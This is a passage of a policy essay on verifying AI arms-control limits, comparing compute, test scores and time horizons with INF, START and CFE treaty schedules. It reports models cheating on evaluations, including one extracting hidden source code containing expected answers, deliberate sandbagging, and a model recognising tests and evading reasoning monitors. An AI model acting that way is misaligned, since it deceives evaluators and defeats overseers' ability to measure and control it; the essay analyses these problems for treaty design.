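| Models released | 1 | 1 | None |
| Copies running | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Inference compute per day | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | Down 75% |
| Users | 10 million | 10 million | None |
| Tasks per day | 40 million | 40 million | None |
| Test score | 80% | 80% | None |

Customers can get exactly as much done as before, and five of the six units reflect that. The sixth, inference compute, falls sharply, though nobody would notice the cut. The lab also has 6,000 idle chips. If its ceiling stays at 8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, it can run 3,000 more copies on them and perform four times as many tasks as it did with the large model.

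A count of released models misses those that a developer keeps for its own use. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the American developer Anthropic in 2026, the evidence included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Under a limit on releases, a developer could stop selling its best model but keep using it for research.

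Copies are hard to define because one loaded copy serves many people at once. In the example, each copy performs 40,000 tasks a day. An inspector would find 1,000 copies by counting loaded weights, but might find 50,000 by counting agents (separate sessions in which a model works through a task by itself).

Counting users would give a student with one question the same weight as a company running thousands of agents, and counting tasks would give correcting a sentence the same weight as writing a large program. The parties could weight each task by the time a person would need to do it, but developers would then have to record what their customers ask for.

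### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

Test scores seem closest to measuring what a capability ceiling would limit, but they depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. A model on its own only reads and writes tokens. The software around it, called the harness, presents the task, carries out the actions the model outputs and controls how much of the model's earlier work is included in its input at the next step.

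In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long sessions.

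Those are the best results from several settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting the two scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent, and at "low" they were 17.5 and 98.0. The Provider Adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved. A new harness can therefore raise a model's score and reduce its inference compute without any change to the weights.

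Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change to the harness for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, a maker of software for running agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The company is describing its own product, but its claim fits the other results.

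People lose track of these conditions easily. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without explaining that the two scores came from different harnesses.

A treaty could name one official harness, as ARC Prize does for its comparisons between companies. The scores would be comparable, but each owner could still run its models in a better harness after the test. If the treaty instead counted the best score in any harness, a model's score could rise above the ceiling years after its approval because somebody had written a better harness for it.

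### Capability in hours of human work

A time horizon expresses test results in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results:

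chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 89 per cent of one-hour tasks and 11 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

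METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
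|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a treaty set a limit of 24 hours, the model would be within the limit by the figure in the first row and over it by the figures in the other two.

The choice of rule would also favour some companies over others. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, measures how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok, with Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek at 75 per cent. METR's standard method lowers the score of a model that cheats a lot, and a lower score would be an advantage under a ceiling. Counting cheating as success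 would remove that advantage, and breaking into a test environment is arguably a dangerous capability in itself. But this rule would push the figures far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continue to improve exponentially at work a computer can mark, but do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff had models design new AI tests and found none of the designs useful.

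Measurements on real work are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses data that Google and OpenAI published about tasks inside the companies. Their models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were 41 and 33 times as long respectively. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the 16 minutes is partly an estimate, but no plausible adjustment of that kind would close a 33-fold gap.

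### Why a percentage cut has no clear meaning

START could reduce attributed warheads by 43 per cent because 43 per cent of 10,500 warheads is a definite number. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no comparable scale. A test may show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gain may be a small improvement in one part of the test's range and a very large one in another.

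Time horizons are expressed in hours, but these hours measure how long tasks take people, not how difficult they are for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that halved the permitted horizon every year would require very small reductions in capability in some years and large ones in others.

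The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours might then be 4 or 23. The trend is much more reliable, since the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a ceiling applies to individual horizons rather than to the trend.

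Tests also become too easy as models improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used another set of tasks, which models must do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came so close to the maximum score that the paper could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December. If negotiators listed specific tests in a treaty annex, they might have to replace them before the treaty entered into force.

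### Reasons to score low

Developers currently want high scores, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent figure. Under a capability ceiling, OpenAI would have reason to submit the 62.7 per cent figure instead, or the 17.5 per cent from the low setting, and either would be an honest result. A less honest developer could train a model to do badly on the treaty's tests. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

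START counted each new missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it. This rule worked because flight tests were hard to hide and hard to do without. A state that never tested a missile with eight warheads could not be sure that it would work with eight. An AI developer gives up nothing by hiding its tests, because it can run a model at full strength inside its own data centre, where no outsider sees it, and then show inspectors a weaker version.

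A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which evaluators rely on. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) cites an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning as part of the evidence that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also cites OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, which a rival government would trust less.

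Outside evaluators also see only what a company lets them see, and can publish even less. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern would be even stronger if the inspectors worked for the Chinese government.

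Models on public sale are easier to check, because a company can hardly hide from its rivals an ability that it sells to customers. American testers can buy access to a Chinese model, and Chinese testers to an American one, and look for the harness that gets the best performance from it. But they can't buy access to internal models, and public versions often refuse dangerous requests that the underlying model could carry out. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models without those safeguards and still stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities. Testing can therefore prove that a model exceeds a capability ceiling, but not that it stays below one.

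### Copies and open weights

Building 1,000 missiles cost roughly a thousand times as much as building one, whereas nearly all the cost of an AI model is in the first copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit in under 15 minutes.

He also notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a copy needs 16 chips, the hardware that trained the model can run between 625 and 6,250 copies at once, each serving many agents. Withdrawing 90 per cent of those copies would be easy to verify at a site under observation, but the operator could restore them just as easily.

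A very small site can hold one copy of a one-terabyte model. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave outside monitored facilities, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is just enough. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall once they have spread. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a drawdown that took companies back to the models of a year earlier would leave them selling weaker AI than people could download for free. Customers would switch to the open models unless the agreement also restricted the data centres that run them.

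The lag also limits how long a government could wait. A closed model that seems too dangerous for general use today may have an open equivalent before negotiators have agreed on a definition of capability. A ban on releasing new weights would stop the problem from growing but would not affect weights already published.

### Limits on inference at monitored sites

Inference compute did worst in the example of the two models, but it is the only one of the six units that an inspector can tie to physical equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal connections but only a slow external one. The external connection would be fast enough for the text users exchange with a model, but too slow for the large updates chips exchange when training a model across several groups. Inspectors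 could then be fairly confident, without reading anyone's conversations, that chips assigned to inference were not taking part in a large training run.

A cap on inference chips would limit how many agents could work at once, which matters most when the danger comes from their numbers, as it might in AI research. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Limiting the chips available for that work would restrain it, whatever the models scored on tests. Like a ceiling on training, the limit would have to fall as models and harnesses became more efficient.

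The cap would do little to limit dangerous tasks that need only a little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the simulated company network took just over five hours and cost about $50. A government could cut the country's inference compute by 90 per cent and still leave enough for a great many such attacks.

The parties might also try to limit the compute spent on each task. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, by flyingpenguin, describes AI Security Institute results in which scores depend on how many tokens and attempts testers allow. But a user could divide a long task into many short pieces, and an inspector who saw only chips and cables would not know that the pieces belonged together.

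### Lists of approved models

The parties could list the models they allow instead of measuring them, much as the CFE states listed types of vehicles. Barnett mentions this as one way to control inference if dangerous models already existed. Inspectors would check that monitored chips ran only approved models.

To identify a model, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from its weights. Changing even one of the billions of weights produces a different fingerprint, so a match shows that the model is the approved one. The calculation has to take place somewhere both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart propose using the secure areas built into some AI chips, which can run jointly approved code without revealing the weights to either side. They caution that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

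In the example, a list would reveal the replacement of the large model at once, because the smaller one has a different fingerprint. The fingerprint would not show whether the smaller model was weaker, equal or stronger, so someone would still have to test it before approval. Developers also update their models often, and every update would need a new entry. An expert group like the one that maintained the CFE lists would need to meet far more often, and a party could delay approvals to hold back the other's companies.

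A list of approved models covers their weights but not their harnesses. If the parties had approved Astra on a score of 62.7 per cent, the same weights could have scored 99.9 per cent the next day with a different harness. The parties could approve each model together with its harness, but much of the harness is ordinary software that customers write for themselves. A list can therefore support a rule about which models run at declared sites, but not a claim about the total capability in use, and it has no effect on copies elsewhere.

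### Capability tests as triggers

A test used as a unit of account has to measure how much capability a party has. If it is used as a trigger, it only has to show that a model has passed a certain point, after which other obligations apply, which might include securing the weights, admitting inspectors or lowering the ceiling on compute. A trigger doesn't need a scale with equal steps, and it can rely on results that establish only the minimum a model can do.

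Companies already use tests in this way. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, and applied its strongest safeguards yet. Evaluators can sometimes judge whether a model crosses a threshold even when a measurement fails, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three time horizons was robust, but METR still concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

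Triggers are harder to apply when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said that its models had not reached that threshold. METR later estimated the company's overall speed-up at almost exactly twofold, with a wide range on either side, and attributed only part of it to AI. Two governments with opposite interests could read the same report and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

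Barnett is doubtful about such lines in general, because benchmarks often miss important abilities and nobody can say in advance which result marks a point of no return. A treaty could allow for this by setting its triggers well below the level the parties fear and counting a positive result from either side's testers, whatever test harness they used. Developers would still gain from scoring low, but they would have to hide an ability from every rival who looked for it. These rules would also produce false alarms, and each side would have a reason to raise them about the other's best commercial models.

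## Interim ceilings and the order of cuts

If two governments agreed to halve their stocks of chips over seven years, with no earlier targets, each could keep every chip until the last month, and neither would know until then whether the other meant to comply. Three of the four treaties therefore set intermediate targets. The INF Treaty and START had interim ceilings, which were higher than the final limits and had to be met earlier. The CFE Treaty required states to remove fixed percentages of their surplus by certain dates.

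The INF and START negotiators also restricted which weapons a state could keep until last, because a state free to choose would scrap its least useful weapons first.

### The four schedules

START's deadlines are in Article II of the text published by the US State Department. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research organisation, gives the schedule for the CFE Treaty. The months in the table run from each treaty's entry into force, except the CFE Treaty's, which run from July 1992.

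| Treaty | Deadline | Requirement | Share of the period elapsed | Share of the total cut due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 29 months | Intermediate-range missiles with no more than 200 warheads per side | 81% | At least 85% |
| INF | 36 months | Zero | 100% | 100% |
| START | 36 months | 9,150 attributed warheads, 2,100 delivery vehicles per side | 43% | 30% |
| START | 60 months | 7,950 attributed warheads, 1,900 delivery vehicles | 71% | 57% |
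| START | 84 months | 6,000 attributed warheads, 1,600 delivery vehicles | 100% | 100% |
| CFE | 16 months | 25% of each state's reduction liability | 40% | 25% |
| CFE | 28 months | 60% of the liability | 70% | 60% |
| CFE | 40 months | All of the liability | 100% | 100% |
| New START | 84 months | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers per side | 100% | 100% |

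The START percentages refer to attributed warheads and assume that each side began with about 10,500. The INF percentage is a minimum. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in all and could have had at most 400 left between them at month 29, so they had to have destroyed at least 2,292 by then.

START and the CFE Treaty both required more of the cuts late in the reduction period. A party reducing at a steady pace within each START phase had to remove about 38 attributed warheads a month in the first phase, 50 in the second and 81 in the third to meet the treaty's ceilings. The CFE states had 16 months to make the first quarter of their cuts, but inspectors used the first 120 days to check the declared inventories. New START was the most permissive of the four treaties, since a party could lawfully put off every reduction until the seventh year.

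The negotiators had practical reasons to start slowly. Both sides needed time to set up elimination sites and train crews, and a small early step let each see the other comply before it gave up much itself. But an agreement that collapses early will have achieved little. Writing about AI agreements in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. START required no reductions in its first two years, because its first deadline came after three. Within two years, the CFE states had to remove a quarter of their surplus and the INF parties had to destroy all their shorter-range missiles.

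Leaving most of the cuts until late in the schedule would suit AI chips even less than it suited missiles. If companies can keep buying new chips, those that retire seven-year-old chips in the last year give up chips they would probably have replaced anyway. An AI schedule would need a ceiling from the start on each side's total stock, including new purchases, rather than a list of old chips to scrap by the end.

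### The first phase of the INF Treaty

Article IV of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty set separate limits on missiles and launchers for month 29. Each side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads, and its deployed and stored missiles together no more than 200. Its deployed launchers could hold missiles carrying no more than 171 warheads, and all its launchers together no more than 200.

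The limits were set in warheads, so the number of missiles a side could keep depended on their type. The Soviet SS-20 counted as three warheads, so a side could deploy 60 missiles if it kept only SS-20s, or 180 if it kept only single-warhead missiles such as the American Pershing II. Under the same ceiling, the Soviet Union thus had to reduce its best missile to a third of the number that the United States could keep.

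The treaty set no monthly quota, but it required both sides to begin reductions when it entered into force and to continue them throughout each phase. Neither side could therefore leave all its first-phase reductions until month 29.

The ratio clause limited which missiles each party could keep, because ballistic missiles could not exceed their November 1987 share of its force. Suppose a state began with 100 ballistic missiles and 300 cruise missiles, each with one warhead. Ballistic missiles made up 25 per cent of its force, so it could keep no more than 50 of them when it cut to 200 missiles. Without the clause, it could have kept all 100 and scrapped only cruise missiles.

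In practice the clause restricted only the United States. All three Soviet types that the treaty lists as existing intermediate-range missiles were ballistic, so the ballistic share of the Soviet force was already 100 per cent and could not rise. The American force included both the ballistic Pershing II and a much slower ground-launched cruise missile, and the clause stopped the United States from keeping its Pershings until last.

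When a party took intermediate-range missiles out of their deployment areas for elimination, it had to withdraw complete units with their launchers and support equipment. These units were Pershing batteries and cruise missile flights for the United States, and SS-20 regiments of two or three battalions for the Soviet Union. The treaty doesn't explain this rule, but the rule made the cuts harder to reverse. If a party had instead taken a few missiles from every regiment, each regiment would have kept its crews, vehicles and bases, and could have returned to full strength quickly if the missiles came back. Inspectors would also have found it harder to confirm that every regiment was slightly under strength than to confirm that one regiment was gone.

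Shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, had a faster schedule. Each side had 90 days to move all deployed missiles and every launcher to elimination sites. Stored missiles had to follow within 12 months, and everything had to be destroyed within 18. Missiles and launchers had to go to sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so neither side could easily reunite them before destruction. The parties therefore gained most of the military benefit within three months, well before destruction was complete.

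Two further rules kept either side from using the reduction period to prepare replacement missiles. Both sides had to stop producing and flight-testing the forbidden missiles on the first day, though they could still launch intermediate-range missiles in order to destroy them. Each side also had to eliminate, within six months, one missile type that it had tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4.

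### Heavy missiles under START

START set interim ceilings on delivery vehicles, attributed warheads and the part of those warheads on ballistic missiles. The ceiling on missile warheads fell from 8,050 at month 36 to 6,750 at month 60 and 4,900 at month 84. That total drop of 3,150 equaled the drop in the ceiling on all warheads over the same period, so a party that stayed at both ceilings would have cut only missile warheads and no bomber warheads, which START already counted leniently.

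The treaty set no interim ceilings for heavy ICBMs, mobile ICBMs or total throw-weight, only limits at the end of the seven years. Of these, the United States cared most about heavy ICBMs. Only the Soviet Union had them, all SS-18s that each counted as ten warheads, and it had to cut them from 308 to 154. Under the treaty alone, it could have kept all 308 until shortly before the deadline and met the earlier ceilings by retiring older missiles.

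The Soviet Union closed this gap in a side letter, promising to destroy 22 SS-18 launchers a year throughout the reduction period, or 154 in all (Federation of American Scientists, *START*, 1991).

| | Start | Month 36 | Month 60 | Month 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 launchers left | 308 | 242 | 198 | 154 |
| Warheads attributed to them | 3,080 | 2,420 | 1,980 | 1,540 |

The SS-18, the Soviet missile that most worried the United States, was therefore cut at an even pace, although the treaty as a whole left most of its cuts until late. START prohibited downloading heavy missiles, so the Soviet Union couldn't lower its warhead count by putting fewer warheads on each SS-18. A side letter let the two governments address heavy missiles, which only the Soviet Union had, while the main text kept the same numbers for both countries. AI negotiators could use a side letter for the largest training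 sites if one country owned nearly all of them.

### Equal ceilings, equal percentages and equal amounts

Parties that start with different stocks can cut to the same level, by the same percentage, or by the same amount. START and the INF Treaty set equal ceilings at every stage. The CFE Treaty set the same final ceilings for both blocs, and each state moved toward its own limits in stages by removing a percentage of its excess.

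The CFE schedule, applied to each bloc as a whole, takes the Warsaw Pact from the 33,191 tanks it declared at signing to about 29,900 at month 16, 25,300 at month 28 and 20,000 at month 40. NATO goes from 25,091 to about 23,600, 21,500 and 19,100 at the same points. The Pact's lead shrinks from 8,100 tanks to 6,300, then 3,800 and 900, so the larger side gives up its advantage gradually and both sides make cuts at every stage.

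The starting positions are much further apart with AI. Suppose one country has ten units of compute and another has one. The table applies four rules to these two countries in three steps.

| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages: each side halves its stock every time | 10 and 1 | 5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.25 | 1.25 and 0.125 |
| Equal amounts: each side removes 0.3 every time | 10 and 1 | 9.7 and 0.7 | 9.4 and 0.4 | 9.1 and 0.1 |
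| Equal ceilings of 5, 2 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 5 and up to 5 | 2 and up to 2 | 1 and up to 1 |
| CFE method: 25%, 60% and 100% of the excess over 1 | 10 and 1 | 7.75 and 1 | 4.6 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Cutting the same amount from both countries' stocks would make no sense here, because the smaller country would be almost disarmed before the larger one had given up a tenth of its stock.

Equal percentage cuts affect the two countries' options differently, even though they sound fair and keep the ratio at ten to one. If building a dangerous system takes one unit of compute, the smaller country loses the ability to build it at the first halving, while the larger one keeps it until the fourth, when its stock falls to 0.625 units. Between the first and fourth halvings, only the larger country could build the system, so the smaller one would have to trust it not to.

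Equal ceilings avoid that problem but allow the smaller country to expand before it reduces. When the ceiling is 5, the country with one unit may lawfully buy four more, and it then has to scrap three to reach 2. The INF Treaty prevented this by stopping production on the first day. An AI agreement could do the same, or it could prohibit either side from rising above its starting level, which would keep the smaller country at 1 throughout. The CFE method gives the same result for the smaller country and lets the larger one come down gradually.

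Small differences in the rate of change also compound. Alexander gives an example from economic growth. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Similarly, if one country cut its compute by 50 per cent a year and the other by 40 per cent, the second would gain a sixfold advantage in ten years. The two countries' percentages would have to match closely, and with an uncertain inventory neither side could be sure that they did.

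The real ratio between the United States and China is probably below ten to one. Epoch AI's import data imply roughly seven to one.

### Why the larger side might agree

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846. The treaty doesn't state why Moscow accepted unequal cuts, but geography is a plausible reason. American missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet territory, while Soviet missiles of the same range could hit America's allies but hardly any of the United States. By giving up more missiles, Moscow removed a direct threat to its cities. A few years later, Gorbachev overruled his generals and accepted unequal cuts in conventional forces too.

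The United States would have more chips to cut in an AI drawdown than China, and it would get less in return than the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. China's chips do not threaten American cities in the way that Pershings threatened Soviet ones, and America would gain little from reducing them if it had to give up seven times as many. To accept that trade, Washington would need to believe that AI development itself was dangerous, whoever was ahead. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumes that it comes to believe this after several alarming incidents. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while China has to behave believably. He finds China's motives easier to explain, because China has the same fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

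The American lead may be worth less than the chip count suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, lists the loss of that lead among the agreement's drawbacks, but estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that better methods spread quickly between the two countries, or get stolen. If so, compute is America's main advantage, which might make Washington less willing to trade it away. The same article predicts that China will do best at applying AI, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing and can build infrastructure faster. With equal compute, the American economy might therefore gain less from AI than China's.

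Washington would probably want concessions in areas where China is stronger. START's negotiators made a similar bargain when they left the Soviet Backfire bomber out of the treaty. In exchange, the Soviet Union declared that it would deploy no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy, and would not give them intercontinental range. The declaration was only politically binding, which made it weaker than a treaty limit, but it let the two sides settle a dispute over one weapon without holding up the rest of the treaty.

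In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that even a willing American president could not simply order the cuts in Plan A, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property claims. The Soviet and American governments, by contrast, owned the missiles they destroyed.

Compensation might reduce the resistance. MIRI suggests that governments could buy the chips, or let companies keep them in monitored facilities and offer cheap electricity in return. It estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a million would cost about $31 billion, although used chips should be cheaper. The purchase price would cover the hardware but not the income that companies expected to earn with it.

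### MIRI's six stages

Appendix C of MIRI's draft describes how the United States and China might reach the full agreement in stages. It calls the sequence hypothetical, "rather than a recommendation", and gives no dates or declining limits.

The two governments begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They also start tracking chips and developing ways to verify limits. In the second stage, they open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms.

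In the third stage, the governments negotiate the actual restrictions and test ways to verify chip use. All the restrictions take effect together in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

The stages in MIRI's appendix are diplomatic steps rather than phased reductions like START's. The first three would come before anything resembling START's entry into force, and once the agreement applied, the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take effect without a higher interim ceiling first. The appendix is still useful as a guide to preparation. The incident channel agreed by the United States and China in September 2026 resembles an item from the second stage, although the two countries have not announced the data exchange that would accompany it.

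### Plan A's rising ceiling

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios (*First look*, 2026) summarised the scenario's advice as slowing everything down.

According to Alexander, the two governments move existing chips to shared, inspected data centres and take joint control of the supply of new ones. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, the governments stop raising the ceiling and use that AI to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

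Plan A is therefore the reverse of a drawdown. It also sets equal ceilings at successive dates, but its supply of compute keeps growing. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, every American receives a yearly compute-linked payment that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Two governments could use the same arrangement in reverse and lower a common capability ceiling together. They would have to decide at every step how far to lower it, because capability has no agreed scale. START needed no such decisions, since its numbers and dates were fixed at signing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, identifies a similar weakness in the original arrangement, Plan A. It argues that the AI Futures Project has written only half of a deal, because the plan has no procedures for making decisions.

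One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether the plan would cap capability, slow its growth proportionally or subtract a fixed amount from it. Another worried that whoever controlled the limit could create scarcity and profit from it. The first reader, who doubts that AI will transform society so quickly, offered to support some restrictions if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent. Steps tied to thresholds like these might win over sceptics, but neither threshold would be reached until the AI responsible was already in wide use.

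The most serious criticism, made in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that if the agreement fails, a race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. The plan lets compute grow while holding back better algorithms. One participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario observed that a breakthrough in algorithms would then have a much larger effect than if governments had slowed the growth of compute instead.

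How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought says the extra risk matters little to someone who already considers human extinction 99 per cent likely. But the plan could make things much worse if, without it, the risk would be 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would prevent a sudden acceleration. The AI Futures Project knows about the problem and proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" as a remedy.

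A drawdown of chips would leave the parties safer if it collapsed, because they would have to build new chips before racing at full speed. Better algorithms would weaken this protection over time by making the remaining chips more powerful. In the same discussion, another participant proposed a variant called Plan A*, which lets algorithms improve but heavily restricts the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years. It is the version of Plan A closest to a drawdown, though it restricts new supply and doesn't require anyone to retire chips.

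### What should go first

A limit on the size of training runs should apply from the first day. A state that built an extra missile during START's first phase could destroy it in the third, but a model trained during the first phase of an AI agreement would still exist in the third, and so might any copies of its weights. If the training ceiling started high and fell slowly, developers could create the models it was meant to prevent. The INF Treaty's immediate ban on production and flight-testing is a better precedent for training than START's gradual ceilings.

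The parties would next limit the supply of new chips, since otherwise companies would replace the ones they retired. They would then have to decide whether to deal with large sites or small ones first. MIRI would let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if they can be secured and monitored, but would require owners of clusters below 1,000 to move their chips into fewer, supervised facilities. This is a sensible first step, because small sites are the hardest to find and every unsupervised chip makes a later percentage cut less reliable.

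Once most chips are under supervision, the largest training clusters should probably close first. They are best able to produce a stronger model, and satellites can detect when their cooling equipment stops. The INF rule on complete units suggests closing whole clusters instead of removing a tenth of the chips from each. A data centre that has lost a tenth of its chips can still train a large model a little more slowly, and its empty racks can be refilled. However, closing the largest sites first would be expensive because they are often the newest and most efficient, so they would be among the last things their owners would want to give up.

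Owners would have the same preference about individual chips, and the parties could counter it with a version of the ratio clause. In the earlier example, a country with a million H100s and a million TPUv7s could halve its H100-equivalents by scrapping every H100 and about 280,000 TPUv7s. If the clause barred newer chips from making up a larger share of the total than before, the country would have to scrap at least 500,000 TPUv7s. The clause would matter most if the newer chips were better at inference than their rated speed suggests.

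Chips that run existing models for the public could be cut last. They do less to advance AI than training clusters, and withdrawing them would cause the most disruption. Inference that developers use for their own AI research might need a limit much earlier, however.

The parties could also separate withdrawal from destruction, as the INF parties did with shorter-range missiles. Owners could disconnect their chips within 90 days and move them to guarded storage, while disposal continued for a year or more. They could store the networking equipment elsewhere, as the INF parties kept missiles and launchers apart, so that nobody could quickly rebuild a training cluster from the stored chips.

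### Exposure between steps

Under equal ceilings of 5, 2 and 1, with no growth allowed, the country that starts with ten units of compute to its rival's one is in little danger during the early steps. It still has five times as much compute as its rival after the first step and twice as much after the second, and it gives up its lead only in the last. Until then the smaller country is at a disadvantage, because the larger one could stop halfway and keep a lead. But the smaller country would also be behind without an agreement, so the early steps do it little harm.

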